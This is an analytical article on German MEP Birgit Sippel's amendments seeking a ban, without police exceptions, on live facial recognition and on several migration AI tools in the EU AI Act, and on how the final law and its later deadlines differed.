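# Birgit Sippel and the European Parliament's ban on live biometric identification in the AI Act, 2021–2023

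## Sippel's role and the Commission's 2021 proposal

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the national governments argued over the text until December 2023. Some of the hardest arguments were about whether the police may use live facial recognition in streets, stations and shops. The Commission proposed a ban with exceptions for the police, but Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat in the Parliament, wanted no exceptions.

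Sippel has been a member of the European Parliament since 2009 and belongs to the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) group. She has been the group's coordinator on the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs since 2014, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. According to *Birgit Sippel*, a profile by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), she was also vice-chair of Parliament's special committee on AI from 2020, and led Parliament's work on laws about private communications, electronic evidence and the screening of people at the EU's external borders.

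Two other members led Parliament's work on the AI Act as co-rapporteurs, who draft Parliament's text and negotiate on its behalf. Brando Benifei, an Italian from Sippel's political group, represented the internal market committee, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, represented her committee, civil liberties.

Each political group picks a coordinator for each committee. The coordinators plan the committee's work and divide reports among the groups. Within their own group, they work out a common line and try to get colleagues to vote for it. As a coordinator, Sippel could press for a position and help gather votes for it, and like any member she could table amendments. She could not settle the wording alone, and several people, including Benifei, developed her group's line on biometric surveillance.

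### From proposal to law

Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national governments, must agree on one text before a Commission proposal becomes law. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted when the proposal came out that the AI Act, as a regulation, would apply directly across the EU. National parliaments do not have to turn it into national law first.

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees jointly led its work on the AI Act. The co-rapporteurs presented a draft report in spring 2022, and members of the two committees proposed amendments in June. The political groups' negotiators then merged rival amendments into compromises, the committees voted on those, and the full Parliament adopted its mandate on 14 June 2023. The mandate was Parliament's negotiating position for the trilogue, the closed talks with the Council and the Commission, where its team could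 concede parts of it.

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of civil society groups, described most of this sequence in *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2022), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. The campaigners reported that the governments were already divided, with home affairs ministers more permissive than justice ministers. A member's amendment from June 2022 was therefore still far from becoming law, and a compromise could drop its wording or keep it under other people's names.

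### What the terms mean

Biometric data are measurements of a body or behaviour that can single a person out, such as the shape of a face or the way someone walks. In a legal analysis for the University of London, Nóra Ni Loideain (2021) found the proposal's definition fully in line with the one in EU data protection law.

In remote biometric identification, a camera captures a passer-by's face. Software turns the image into a numerical template and compares it with the templates in a database, such as a police watch list. If two templates are similar enough, the operator gets an alert. The system has to check everyone who walks past, because nobody knows beforehand whether the wanted person is there.

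The Commission wrote that last condition into recital 8 of its proposal (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles). Parltrack's *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022), an online compilation, reproduces the Commission's wording alongside the changes members wanted. The recital describes identification at a distance "without prior knowledge whether the targeted person will be present". At a passport gate, by contrast, the traveller presents a document and the machine checks one face against one picture.

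In real-time identification, capture, comparison and identification happen at once or without significant delay. The Commission did not specify how long a delay had to be to count as significant, but it added that nobody should be able to evade the rules by building in a short one. Retrospective identification, which the legal texts call "post" identification, is the same comparison run later on existing material, such as recordings from security cameras or private phones.

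A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to the public, whoever owns it, even if entry requires a ticket or is restricted by age. Streets and most transport infrastructure qualify, and cinemas, theatres and shops usually do too. The definition excludes homes, private clubs, offices, factories and the internet. The Commission wanted doubtful places to be decided case by case.

### Article 5 as the Commission wrote it

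Article 5 set out the uses of AI that the Commission wanted to ban. *AI Act proposal*, a set of slides for the national governments by the official Kilian Gross (2021), listed four of them: manipulation by subliminal techniques, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement. Only the ban on real-time identification had exceptions. The European Commission worded this carefully in its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, writing of prohibiting certain harmful practices but of "specific restrictions and safeguards" for police use of remote biometric identification.

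The general rule was that the police may not use real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces. They could depart from it only where the use was strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or preventing a terrorist attack;
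- detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting the perpetrator or suspect of an offence on the list that EU countries use for the European Arrest Warrant, provided that the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned.

The exception for suspects was the broadest. The arrest-warrant list has 32 categories of offence, including fraud, swindling and the forgery of administrative documents as well as terrorism, murder and human trafficking. The three-year threshold refers to the maximum sentence the law allows, regardless of what a particular suspect is likely to get.

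Under the Commission's proposal, police who wanted to run live facial recognition at a railway station to find an armed robbery suspect would need a national law permitting it, because each member state could choose whether to allow real-time identification, for which of the permitted purposes, and for which offences. In a country without such a law, the ban would apply with no exceptions. Where a law existed, the police would have to weigh how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system against the effect of its use on the rights of everyone concerned. They would also have to limit the time, the place and the people sought.

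The police would then send a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority, which could approve it only if satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use was necessary and proportionate. In a justified case of urgency, the police could start using the system first and ask for permission during or after its use. The Commission set no deadline in hours for that request and did not specify what should happen to the results if the authority refused.

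Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, defended this design in a letter of 10 May 2021 to members of Parliament who had protested against an earlier draft. Von der Leyen (2021) agreed with them that mass surveillance technology could have a chilling effect on democracy. She argued for exceptions because the same systems can help to find missing children or to act against an imminent terrorist threat. Rasmus Andresen's *MEP Letter to the Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Biometric Surveillance* (2021) reproduces her argument in full. She also mentioned help for visually impaired people, an odd example because a ban on police use would not have affected it. She called the exceptions few and narrowly defined. That is fair for missing children but harder to accept for the exception on suspects, because the list of offences is long, even though it is closed, as she pointed out.

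### What the ban left out

The ban covered live use by the police. If officers recorded the crowd at the station and ran the comparison the next day, Article 5 did not apply, so they did not have to ask a court first under that article. The Commission classed retrospective identification as high-risk, which meant allowing it subject to requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Von der Leyen promised outside assessment of such systems before they came into use and "4-eyes" control, under which two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

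Reclaim Your Face considered this the wrong way round. In its view, retrospective use was far more common than live use and would let the authorities search hours, days or months of footage to identify journalists or people seeking reproductive healthcare. The point about footage is strong, because where cameras record continuously, a delay does little to protect the people recorded, and the police can choose whom to look for after the event.

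The other gap was that the ban in Article 5 covered only law enforcement, so it did not apply to supermarkets, universities or town councils. It also did not apply to border authorities acting outside law enforcement, which mattered to Sippel's work on migration. EU data protection law already forbids processing biometric data to identify people except under specific conditions, and von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act would complement those rules and leave them in force. The campaigners therefore somewhat overstated the gap when they concluded that all these operators could still put people under surveillance. But a shop that met one of the conditions, for example by obtaining explicit consent, would face no further ban under the AI Act.

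### Sippel's record, in 2021 and after

The best-known protests and debates of 2021 include no statement by Sippel on any of this. One of these protests, which von der Leyen answered, followed a leak. On 13 April 2021 the press reported on an early draft of the proposal, in which the Commission would have exempted public authorities acting for public security from a ban on indiscriminate surveillance. Two days later 40 members (Breyer, Alametsä and colleagues, 2021) wrote to the Commission to demand that it remove this exemption and clearly ban biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. Sippel did not sign the letter, though two of her fellow German Social Democrats, Evelyne Gebhardt and Tiemo Wölken, did.

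Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021) counted 61 members who had signed this letter or a second one the following day. A month earlier, according to EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021), a larger group had asked in another letter for the option to ban AI applications incompatible with fundamental rights. Benifei helped lead that effort. Neither article lists all the signatories, so they do not establish whether Sippel signed either of the other two letters.

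Parliament's fullest debate on the subject that year took place on 4 October, over a report on AI in criminal law by Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member of S&D. The report had no legal force, but it called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, and several speakers treated it as a signal for the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021) contains neither a speech nor a written statement by Sippel. Benifei, speaking for S&D, said that the risk of abuse was too great and that the exceptions in Article 5 should be removed. Ibán García del Blanco, another Social Democrat, also backed the report, but he called it a middle way and warned against delaying tools that could support the security forces.

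Tom Vandenkendelaere replied for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). He wanted the police to be able to use the full potential of AI, including facial recognition in public, under strong oversight and with prior authorisation where necessary. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner for home affairs, cited the murder that summer of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries, after which the police had used camera systems to catch the suspects within the hour. The police were working from part of a car's registration number, however, so the case is good evidence that camera networks help detectives but weak evidence that detectives need facial recognition.

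Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* reported that members had rejected amendments from some in the EPP to delete the call for a ban. Parliament then adopted the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). Benifei had thus publicly stated the demand to delete the police exceptions as the position of Sippel's group eight months before the amendments that carry Sippel's name.

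Those amendments make up most of her record on the AI Act. Parltrack lists 441 of them under her name, dated 13 June 2022, including changes to Article 5. Social Democrat members tabled many of their amendments jointly, and a member could sign more than one set. Some of the 441 conflict with each other. Amendment 314 would rewrite the first recital so that the law's purpose begins with the protection of fundamental rights, health, safety and the environment. Amendment 316 would keep the internal market first and add the environment to the interests that the law protects, so only one of the two could have gone into the final text. The total is therefore higher than the number of separate demands, and Sippel's signature is evidence that she supported an amendment, but not that she drafted it.

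The best source for Sippel's own reasoning is a speech she gave at an event that Reclaim Your Face and a cross-party group of members held in the Parliament. *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, the Pirate Party member who moderated the event, quotes a passage from the speech. The press release is undated, but the speakers described Parliament's position as still in the making, which places the event before June 2023. Sippel later wrote *Towards Ethical and Transparent Artificial Intelligence*, an article about Parliament's part in protecting fundamental rights that centres on the AI Act. She has continued to work on the subject, and her official European Parliament page, *Birgit SIPPEL*, lists a March 2026 question to the Commission about the transfer of Europeans' biometric data to the Trump administration.

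## Her case for a ban without police exceptions

Sippel set out her reasons at an event in Parliament on 8 November 2022, six months before the committees voted on the AI Act. The Greens/EFA invitation, *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022), gives that date and lists her among the ten members who hosted the event. A Silicon Republic news report, *EU lawmakers are calling for a full ban on biometric surveillance*, gives the same date. She was defending demands that she and her colleagues had tabled as amendments five months earlier.

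In the passage that Patrick Breyer published, Sippel objected to treating biometric surveillance as a future danger, because "it is already happening". She said that more AI systems would "automate and normalise a culture of suspicion", and that she would not accept such systems even if they made no errors. She also criticised an exemption for the EU's own databases, which matters mostly for migration.

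Some evidence supported her first point. AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance* describes an open letter in which 53 civil society organisations named football fans, schoolchildren, commuters and shoppers among the Europeans already subjected to biometric surveillance. Silicon Republic reported that Ireland's justice department had announced plans that year to let the national police use facial recognition. Neither source shows how widespread biometric surveillance was, but a ban would evidently have required some operators to stop using it.

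Her remark about errors did more to set her position apart. Sippel ruled out in advance reconsidering her position if the software improved, as someone who objected only to mistakes would have to. In the published passage, she gives no reason for this beyond the words about suspicion. At the event, Breyer argued that people who constantly feel watched cannot stand up freely for their rights, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, said that civil society under surveillance is not free. The amendments Sippel signed contain a similar argument.

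### Mistakes and deterrence

The amendments contain two arguments against remote biometric identification. One is that the software makes mistakes, which affect some groups more than others. The other is that, even if the software is accurate, people who know the police can identify them in the street may avoid demonstrations or watch what they say.

The Commission had accepted both points. It wrote in recital 18 of its proposal that live identification could "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling, and in recital 33 that technical inaccuracies could lead to biased results, especially by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. It proposed to address these risks by limiting police use and applying the requirements for high-risk systems. Sippel and her co-signatories made the same observations but concluded that the EU should prohibit the systems.

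They often kept the Commission's sentences, as the texts on Parltrack show. Amendment 448 keeps the passage about constant surveillance, ends with a call for prohibition and does not mention errors. Amendment 447 adds the sentences on biased results from recital 33, where amendments 544 and 545 would have deleted them. It also states that live and retrospective identification differ little in their effect on people's rights.

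Amendment 456, a proposed recital 18a, relies only on arguments about accuracy. It notes that security cameras often produce poor images, that faces change over time, and that face recognition performs considerably worse on children than on adults. This is a weak basis for a permanent ban, because the text acknowledges that the technology is improving. If it improved enough, this reasoning would no longer apply, but the reasoning in amendment 448 still would.

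### A crowd of 100,000

An invented example helps to assess the argument about errors. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station and the police are looking for 10 of them. The software recognises 9 out of 10 wanted people and wrongly matches 1 in every 1,000 of the others. Testers measure these two rates separately because making the system stricter reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more wanted people.

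The system will raise 9 correct alarms. It will also raise about 100 false ones, because it wrongly matches one in a thousand of the 99,990 people in the crowd who are not wanted. An officer who responds to an alarm therefore has about a 1 in 12 chance of finding the right person.

This also helps explain a figure in Patrick Breyer's *AI proposal*, his reply to Commission President von der Leyen. He wrote of "error rates (false positives) of up to 99%" but cited no source. The figure is plausible as the share of alarms that are wrong, because with only one wanted person in the crowd, there would be at most 1 correct alarm for about 100 false ones. It would be absurd as the share of passers-by whom the software mistakes for somebody else.

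Better software changes the result a great deal:

| Wrong matches among people who are not wanted | Correct alarms | False alarms | People scanned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | about 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | about 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | about 1 | 100,000 |
| None, and no wanted person missed | 10 | 0 | 100,000 |

An average error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose that the software wrongly matches 3 in 1,000 people from a group that makes up one fifth of the crowd, and 1 in 2,000 of everyone else. The total is still about 100 false alarms, but about 60 of them involve that group. Amendment 447 describes this discrimination, which an operator who checks only the overall rate would not notice.

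False matches have harmed people in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a retail chain whose bad matches led to confrontations with customers, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and to the search of an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators barred the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. In another case, a white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail because of a false match. These cases show that people act on false matches without checking them properly, though they don't show how often European police would make mistakes with a live system.

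The error argument no longer applies in the last row of the table, where the police stop ten people and all ten are wanted. But the system still scanned 99,990 other people to find them. Accuracy may even deter people more strongly from demonstrating, because those who fear being identified can no longer hope that the software will miss them.

Hungary later provided an example. According to AlgorithmWatch's petition *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now*, Hungarian police may use face recognition even for minor offences, including jaywalking and attending the Pride parade. A marcher there has more to fear from a correct match than from a wrong one. The case shows what a government may want to do with the technology, but it does not show that narrow exceptions are unworkable, because the Commission's exceptions would not have allowed live identification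 for such minor offences.

The strength of the deterrent effect is uncertain. The 53 organisations wrote that in Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong, fear of the technology was in some cases enough to suppress protest. They did not measure how many people stayed at home, and a European court order allowing the technology for one afternoon at one station might have much less effect. Sippel's phrase about a culture of suspicion suggests an objection that does not depend on deterrence. The police would be checking everyone in the crowd against a list of suspects without having any reason to suspect them.

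### What the amendments would have changed

Sippel signed two amendments that proposed different rewrites of the ban. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023) lists Benifei, Sippel and seven other Social Democrats as signatories of amendment 1237, and Vitanov, Sippel and four others as signatories of amendment 1244. Only Sippel, Bettina Vollath and Tsvetelina Penkova signed both.

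Amendment 1237 would have removed the exceptions to the ban on using remote biometric identification systems and extended the ban to privately accessible spaces and the internet. Amendment 1244 would also have banned selling such systems or putting them into service, and it was not limited to live identification or law enforcement. It would therefore have covered a supermarket looking for known shoplifters and detectives searching last week's footage. It is unclear whether amendment 1237 dropped the same two limits, because Parltrack runs deleted and inserted words together, but Benifei, the amendment's first signatory, said at the November event that the ban should cover both live and later identification.

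The wider version is harder to defend with the arguments in the recitals. The risk of deterring people from assembling is a serious objection to cameras in a public square, but a much weaker one to a system inside a factory. The case for banning sales is better, because once a police force owns the software, outsiders will struggle to find out how the force uses it. In the committees' voting order, amendment 1244 came before amendment 1237, which would fall if 1244 passed. Both would fall if the committees adopted a compromise text.

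The exceptions were separate points in Article 5, so members had to propose deleting each one. Sippel signed six amendments to do this, two for each exception. Amendments 1246 and 1252 covered the exception for finding missing children and other victims, 1257 and 1265 covered the one for threats to life and terrorist attacks, and 1272 and 1277 covered the one for suspects. In each pair, one amendment came from Vitanov's group of signatories and the other from Benifei's.

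Many other MEPs shared her position. The European Parliament voting list shows ten identical amendments to delete the exception for missing children. Their signatories included Greens, members of The Left, the liberal co-rapporteur Tudorache and Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group. According to a September 2022 campaign article on EDRi's website, 24 members "representing 158 MEPs" demanded a complete ban.

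Sippel also co-signed amendments to delete the safeguards: the weighing of harms (1350 and 1351), prior approval (1368 and 1370) and the rules on national laws (1382 and 1386). Without any exceptions, there would have been nothing for a court to approve. Deleting the safeguards but keeping the exceptions would have been dangerous. Three Swedish members of the EPP, Jörgen Warborn, Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, proposed deleting both the same paragraphs and the ban itself, which would have left live identification outside Article 5.

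Two further amendments, signed by Sippel, Vitanov and Benifei, dealt with the databases used to identify people on camera. Amendment 1288 would have banned building or expanding biometric databases by indiscriminately collecting material from social media profiles or security cameras. Amendment 1316 would have stopped the police from using private facial recognition databases. In the station example, a watch list of wanted people lets the police identify only the people on it. If the police could search a private collection of photographs from social media, they could also identify many of the other 99,990 people. The two amendments would therefore have been useful even if Parliament had kept some exceptions for the police.

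The same arguments recur in her amendments on other kinds of policing. Amendments 1222 and 1307 would have banned systems that predict crime from people's profiles or from places. Their supporters relied partly on the presumption of innocence, an argument that again does not depend on the systems' accuracy. Amendments 1225 and 1395 targeted polygraphs and similar tools for detecting emotions or trustworthiness. The related recitals, however, rely heavily on the argument that such tools make errors, and amendment 518 states that reading emotional states from facial expressions has "no scientific basis". Amendment 1300 would have banned systems that sort people by characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

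She did not try to ban all police AI, though. Under Amendment 581, systems for detecting deepfakes, assessing the reliability of evidence and analysing crime would have stayed in the high-risk category.

Amendments 2812 and 2828 would have raised the maximum fine for a prohibited practice from €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover to €50 million or 10%, whichever was higher. The largest fines would have fallen on companies, because police forces have no turnover and amendment 2812 let each member state decide whether and how much to fine its public authorities. This made the ban on sales in amendment 1244 more important, because it would have exposed suppliers to fines even in countries that did not fine their police.

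### Missing children and wanted suspects

Von der Leyen's defence of the exceptions is strongest when a child has been kidnapped. Suppose the police have a recent photograph and good reason to think the kidnapper will take the child through one station that afternoon. A court allows them to scan the crowd for six hours, with only the child's face on the watch list. A short list gives the software fewer chances to make a false match, and an officer can compare the two pictures before anyone acts. Finding the child would justify even several false alarms.

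That answers much of the error argument. Amendment 456 is a partial reply, because the software works worst on children and the police may have only an old photograph. But poor odds of success hardly justify forbidding the search, though they are a reason to keep looking by other means as well. Patrick Breyer also objected that von der Leyen had not given a single example of the technology proving effective. He was right to ask for one, but its absence from her letter does not prove that none exists.

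Court approval does less to answer the objection about surveillance. A judge can limit the purpose, the hours, the place and the watch list, but the system still has to scan everybody who walks past. Passers-by cannot see who is on the list that day. The cameras and software may also have to be installed in advance so that the police can use them at short notice, and people may react to the cameras even when they are off.

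A supporter of the exceptions could reply that brief, publicly announced searches do not amount to constant surveillance. Police officers already stand in stations and check every face against a photograph, and few people consider that an attack on their freedom of assembly. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for a single search, but less so as searches multiply, because software can compare 100,000 faces with a long list, which officers cannot do.

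The exception for suspects made it likely that authorisations would multiply. Breyer argued that, with thousands of people wanted for serious crimes at any time, it would justify permanent and ubiquitous face surveillance. A single order could not have allowed permanent surveillance, since each use needed its own authorisation. But the Commission's conditions did not cap the number of orders, so a busy station could be subject to one after another. A government that wanted only to find kidnapped children and stop imminent attacks could have dropped this exception and kept the other two. But when the EPP later tried to restore exceptions, its proposals again included suspects in serious crimes, Agence Europe reported.

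Sippel's position also has a drawback. Under amendments 1246 and 1252, the police could not have used live identification even in the kidnapping example, with a judge's approval and a good chance of success. Sippel does not address that case in the published passage from her speech, but her refusal to accept even error-free systems implies that she would still have said no. That is consistent if scanning a whole crowd is wrong in itself. Someone who opposes live identification only because it deters people from protesting would find it much harder to reject a few hours of scanning to save a child.

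## Her attempt to restrict AI in migration and border control

The dispute over live facial recognition was mainly about its use by police. Border guards, visa officers and asylum officials use similar technology, and the Commission proposed looser rules for some of it. Sippel signed amendments to tighten these rules and to ban several tools that authorities use to assess people who come to Europe. Her recorded statements on migration concern only the EU's databases, so her signature is the only evidence that she supported the other demands.

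### Border authorities and the EU's databases

The Commission's proposed ban did not cover border authorities acting outside law enforcement. Under recital 23 of the proposal, real-time identification for purposes other than law enforcement, "including by competent authorities", would need no authorisation under the AI Act. A border agency scanning a ferry terminal for people without a valid visa would therefore not have needed the approval that the Act would have required of police looking for a robbery suspect there.

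Sippel signed amendments 500 and 501, which would both have deleted recital 23. Deleting the recital alone would have changed little, because Article 5 itself limited the ban to law enforcement. Amendment 1244 would have removed that limit by applying the ban whatever the purpose. According to Patrick Breyer's press release, speakers at the November 2022 event wanted the ban to cover border control too.

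The other gap was in Article 83, which dealt with systems already in use. It exempted AI components of the EU's large shared databases, including these three:

- the Schengen Information System (SIS), which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, people whom a country has refused entry, and stolen objects;
- the Visa Information System (VIS), which holds visa applications with the applicants' photographs and fingerprints;
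- Eurodac, which holds the fingerprints of asylum seekers and of people caught crossing the EU's external border irregularly.

An AI component of the database, such as software that matches faces or estimates risk, would have been exempt if it came into service before the AI Act had applied for 12 months. The authorities could therefore have added new AI during that first year and kept it outside the rules. The exemption would have ended only if a change to the law governing the database significantly altered the component's design or purpose.

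Article 83 also mattered for Sippel's other migration amendments because the Commission had exempted these components from the whole regulation, including the bans in Article 5. Even if Parliament had prohibited risk profiling at the border, a profiling tool already running inside one of the databases could have stayed in use.

At the November event, Sippel said that the databases were "initially excluded" and that "this loophole in Article 83 should be deleted". The word "initially" implies that the exclusion was temporary, but the Commission's exemption had no end date.

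Amendment 2943 would have done what she asked by deleting Article 83. That would have affected much more than migration, because the article also exempted every other high-risk system already on the market until someone significantly changed it. An employer with old recruitment software, for example, would have lost the exemption. The milder Amendment 2953 would have kept the exemption but required evaluators to apply the AI Act's requirements whenever they reviewed a database. The Commission had only wanted them to take the requirements into account "where applicable".

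### Profiling, forecasting and asylum decisions

Most of the migration tools that Sippel wanted to prohibit were on the Commission's high-risk list. The amendments on Parltrack would have moved them from that list to Article 5:

| Use of AI by migration authorities | Commission's proposal | Amendments that Sippel signed |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk that a person poses | High-risk | Prohibited (1322, 1399); removed from the high-risk list (3197, 3200) |
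| Forecasting movement in order to stop migration | Not on either list | Prohibited (1328, 1400) |
| Helping to assess asylum, visa and residence applications | High-risk | Prohibited (1332, 1401); removed from the high-risk list (3209, 3210) |
| Lie detectors and emotion detection | High-risk | Prohibited (1225, 1395); removed from the high-risk list (3193, 3194) |
| Checking whether documents are genuine | High-risk | Still high-risk |

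Removing the entries made sense only together with the bans. If Parliament had removed the entries but rejected the bans, risk profiling would have been neither prohibited nor classified as high-risk.

Amendments 1322, 1328 and 1332 would have added items to the list of prohibited practices. Amendments 1399, 1400 and 1401 repeated nearly the same words as separate paragraphs at the end of Article 5, where they are not complete sentences and prohibit nothing.

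The ban on profiling covered security risks, health risks and the risk of irregular immigration. It exempted only systems whose sole purpose was to identify people's care and support needs, such as AI that an asylum office might use to find applicants who might need treatment for trauma. The ban would have prevented a border agency from using AI to pick out travellers likely to overstay their visas. The amendment made no allowance for emergencies, so it would also have ruled out AI that used travellers' personal data to assess infection risk during an epidemic.

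The ban proposed in Amendment 1328 covered predictions of individual or collective movement made to stop migration or border crossings, and predictions that could foreseeably lead to that. The second part is difficult to apply because a government that predicts 5,000 arrivals next month can use the figure to prepare beds or to send more border guards. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*, a joint statement by the civil liberties group Statewatch and other organisations, warned that wrong forecasts could leave countries unprepared and people without access to protection. It asked for such predictive systems to be classed as high-risk, which would suit forecasts made for planning better than a ban.

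Amendment 1332 was the broadest of the three. It would have prohibited any AI intended to help officials assess whether someone qualifies for asylum, a visa or a residence permit. It had no exception for tools that work in the applicant's favour, such as one that picks out strong claims for quick approval.

A month before the amendments, *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022), by the digital rights organisation Access Now, proposed some of the same ideas: a ban on AI-based risk assessment and profiling in migration, and a change to Article 83 so that the law would cover the databases. Access Now developed the proposals with EDRi, Statewatch, the researcher Petra Molnar and PICUM, a network that supports undocumented migrants. The overlap suggests, but does not prove, that the campaigners influenced the amendments.

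Sippel's amendments conflict on border surveillance. Amendment 3060 would have listed remote biometric identification as high-risk and named border surveillance as one of its settings. Amendment 1244 would have prohibited the same technology in publicly accessible spaces, and amendment 3058 would have deleted the entry that 3060 expanded. The published amendments include no explanation for the difference. Amendment 3067 would have added systems that use biometric data to detect a person's presence, for example near a border, to the high-risk list.

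### One asylum application under two sets of rules

A hypothetical case illustrates why it mattered whether a system was classed as "high-risk" or "prohibited". A woman applies for asylum, and an official interviews her. The asylum office's software compares the transcript with reports on her country and thousands of earlier cases, then rates her claim as unlikely to succeed.

The Commission's proposal would have classed this software as high-risk. Its maker would have had to meet the requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight before selling it, and the office could then have used it. The official could have disregarded the low rating, but might also have read the transcript more sceptically because of it.

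The high-risk label would not by itself have made the software lawful. In recital 41, the Commission wrote that any use must also comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and with other EU and national law.

Amendment 1332 would have banned anyone from selling the software for this purpose and the office from using it. The official would have read the same transcript and reports without a rating. Software could still have checked the woman's passport for signs of forgery, subject to the high-risk rules.

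The ban would have protected an applicant from a bad rating by the software, but a tired or prejudiced official could still have treated her unfairly. The office would also have lost whatever time the software saves, which matters to people who wait years for an answer.

Sippel also signed amendments that would have helped the woman if the software had remained legal. Amendments 1151 and 1153 would have entitled her to an explanation of AI's role in the decision, the main factors and the data about her. Under amendment 2773 she could have complained to a supervisory authority, which would have had six months to decide. Amendment 2778 would have let a non-profit organisation complain for her, which would be valuable if she did not speak the language or had already had to leave the country.

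### The case for safeguards

The Commission shared much of the concern behind Sippel's amendments. In recital 39, it wrote that migrants are often vulnerable and depend on what the authorities decide. This made accuracy, non-discrimination and transparency "particularly important", so it concluded that the tools should be classified as high-risk. They would also have had to comply with existing EU rules on asylum procedures and visas. A supporter of the Commission's approach could add that software is easier to test than an official, because an office can run the same 1,000 cases through it twice and look for differences between nationalities.

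Access Now replied in a blog post that technical changes and procedural safeguards cannot fix some systems. Whether that is true depends on the tool. A laboratory can establish whether a passport is forged, so testers can measure how often forgery-detection software is wrong. They cannot do the same for predictions that someone will overstay a visa, because an applicant who is refused never gets the chance to show that she would have gone home on time. Asylum software that learns from earlier decisions has a similar weakness, since it may repeat their errors.

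The case for a ban is therefore strong for risk profiling and for software that rates asylum claims, but weaker for everything else that amendment 1332 covered. An exception like the one for care needs would have preserved some useful tools without letting authorities use software to justify a refusal.

### What Parliament accepted

Parliament accepted Sippel's demand on the databases but not the main migration bans. *Historic vote in the European Parliament*, a campaigners' statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that the mandate of 14 June 2023 brought the EU's migration databases under the AI Act. It also lists a ban on emotion recognition in border management, which overlaps with amendments 1225 and 1395. PICUM's *AI Act: European Parliament endorses protections against AI in migration* welcomed the high-risk classification of the hand-held face and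 fingerprint scanners that police use to check people's residence status on the spot.

The bans on profiling and forecasting were already missing from the text before the plenary vote. The day before the vote, in *EU: AI Act at risk as European Parliament may legitimize abusive technologies*, Amnesty International (2023) was still urging members to prohibit profiling systems that target migrants and forecasts that governments use to deny people the right to asylum.

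Parliament did not add either ban. After the vote, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished a statement calling the omission a failure to uphold human rights for migrants, refugees and asylum seekers. The campaigners who had praised the rest of the mandate complained of "a thick line between the haves and the have nots", according to the Centre.

### The final law and its deadlines

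The final Act moved further from Sippel's position. Its ban on real-time identification again covers only law enforcement, and recital 19 excludes border control areas from publicly accessible spaces, so the gap for border authorities remains. The Act classes lie detectors, individual risk assessments and tools that help to decide asylum, visa and residence applications as high-risk, much as the Commission had proposed. It neither bans forecasting nor classes it as high-risk. It also removes software that verifies travel documents from the high-risk list, where Sippel's amendments would have kept it.

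The Gunda Werner Institute's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Menschenrechte* (2024) criticised the result as a parallel legal framework that gives refugees less protection than other people. The institute, part of Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, pointed to exemptions for migration and security authorities. For example, migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU's database that the public cannot see. The institute also accused the EU of deliberately violating refugees' rights, but intent is harder to establish from the text of a law.

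Sippel achieved more on the large databases. Article 111, which replaced Article 83, gives their older AI components a deadline instead of an indefinite exemption. Under the current wording, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the bans in Article 5 apply to these components regardless of that deadline. This conflicts with Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, which gave 2031 as the start of the ban on remote identification for police use of the databases. Evaluators still only have to take the other requirements into account when they review a database, so the stricter wording of amendment 2953 did not survive.

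Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they explained that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the wording of Article 111 produce these dates:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices in the original Act, including in the EU databases | Since 2 February 2025 |
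| High-risk rules for new migration systems | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for systems that public authorities already use by then | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Compliance by AI components of the EU databases in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

EDRi criticised the wait until 2030 for the databases. The wait is long, but public authorities have only about five months less for their other existing systems.

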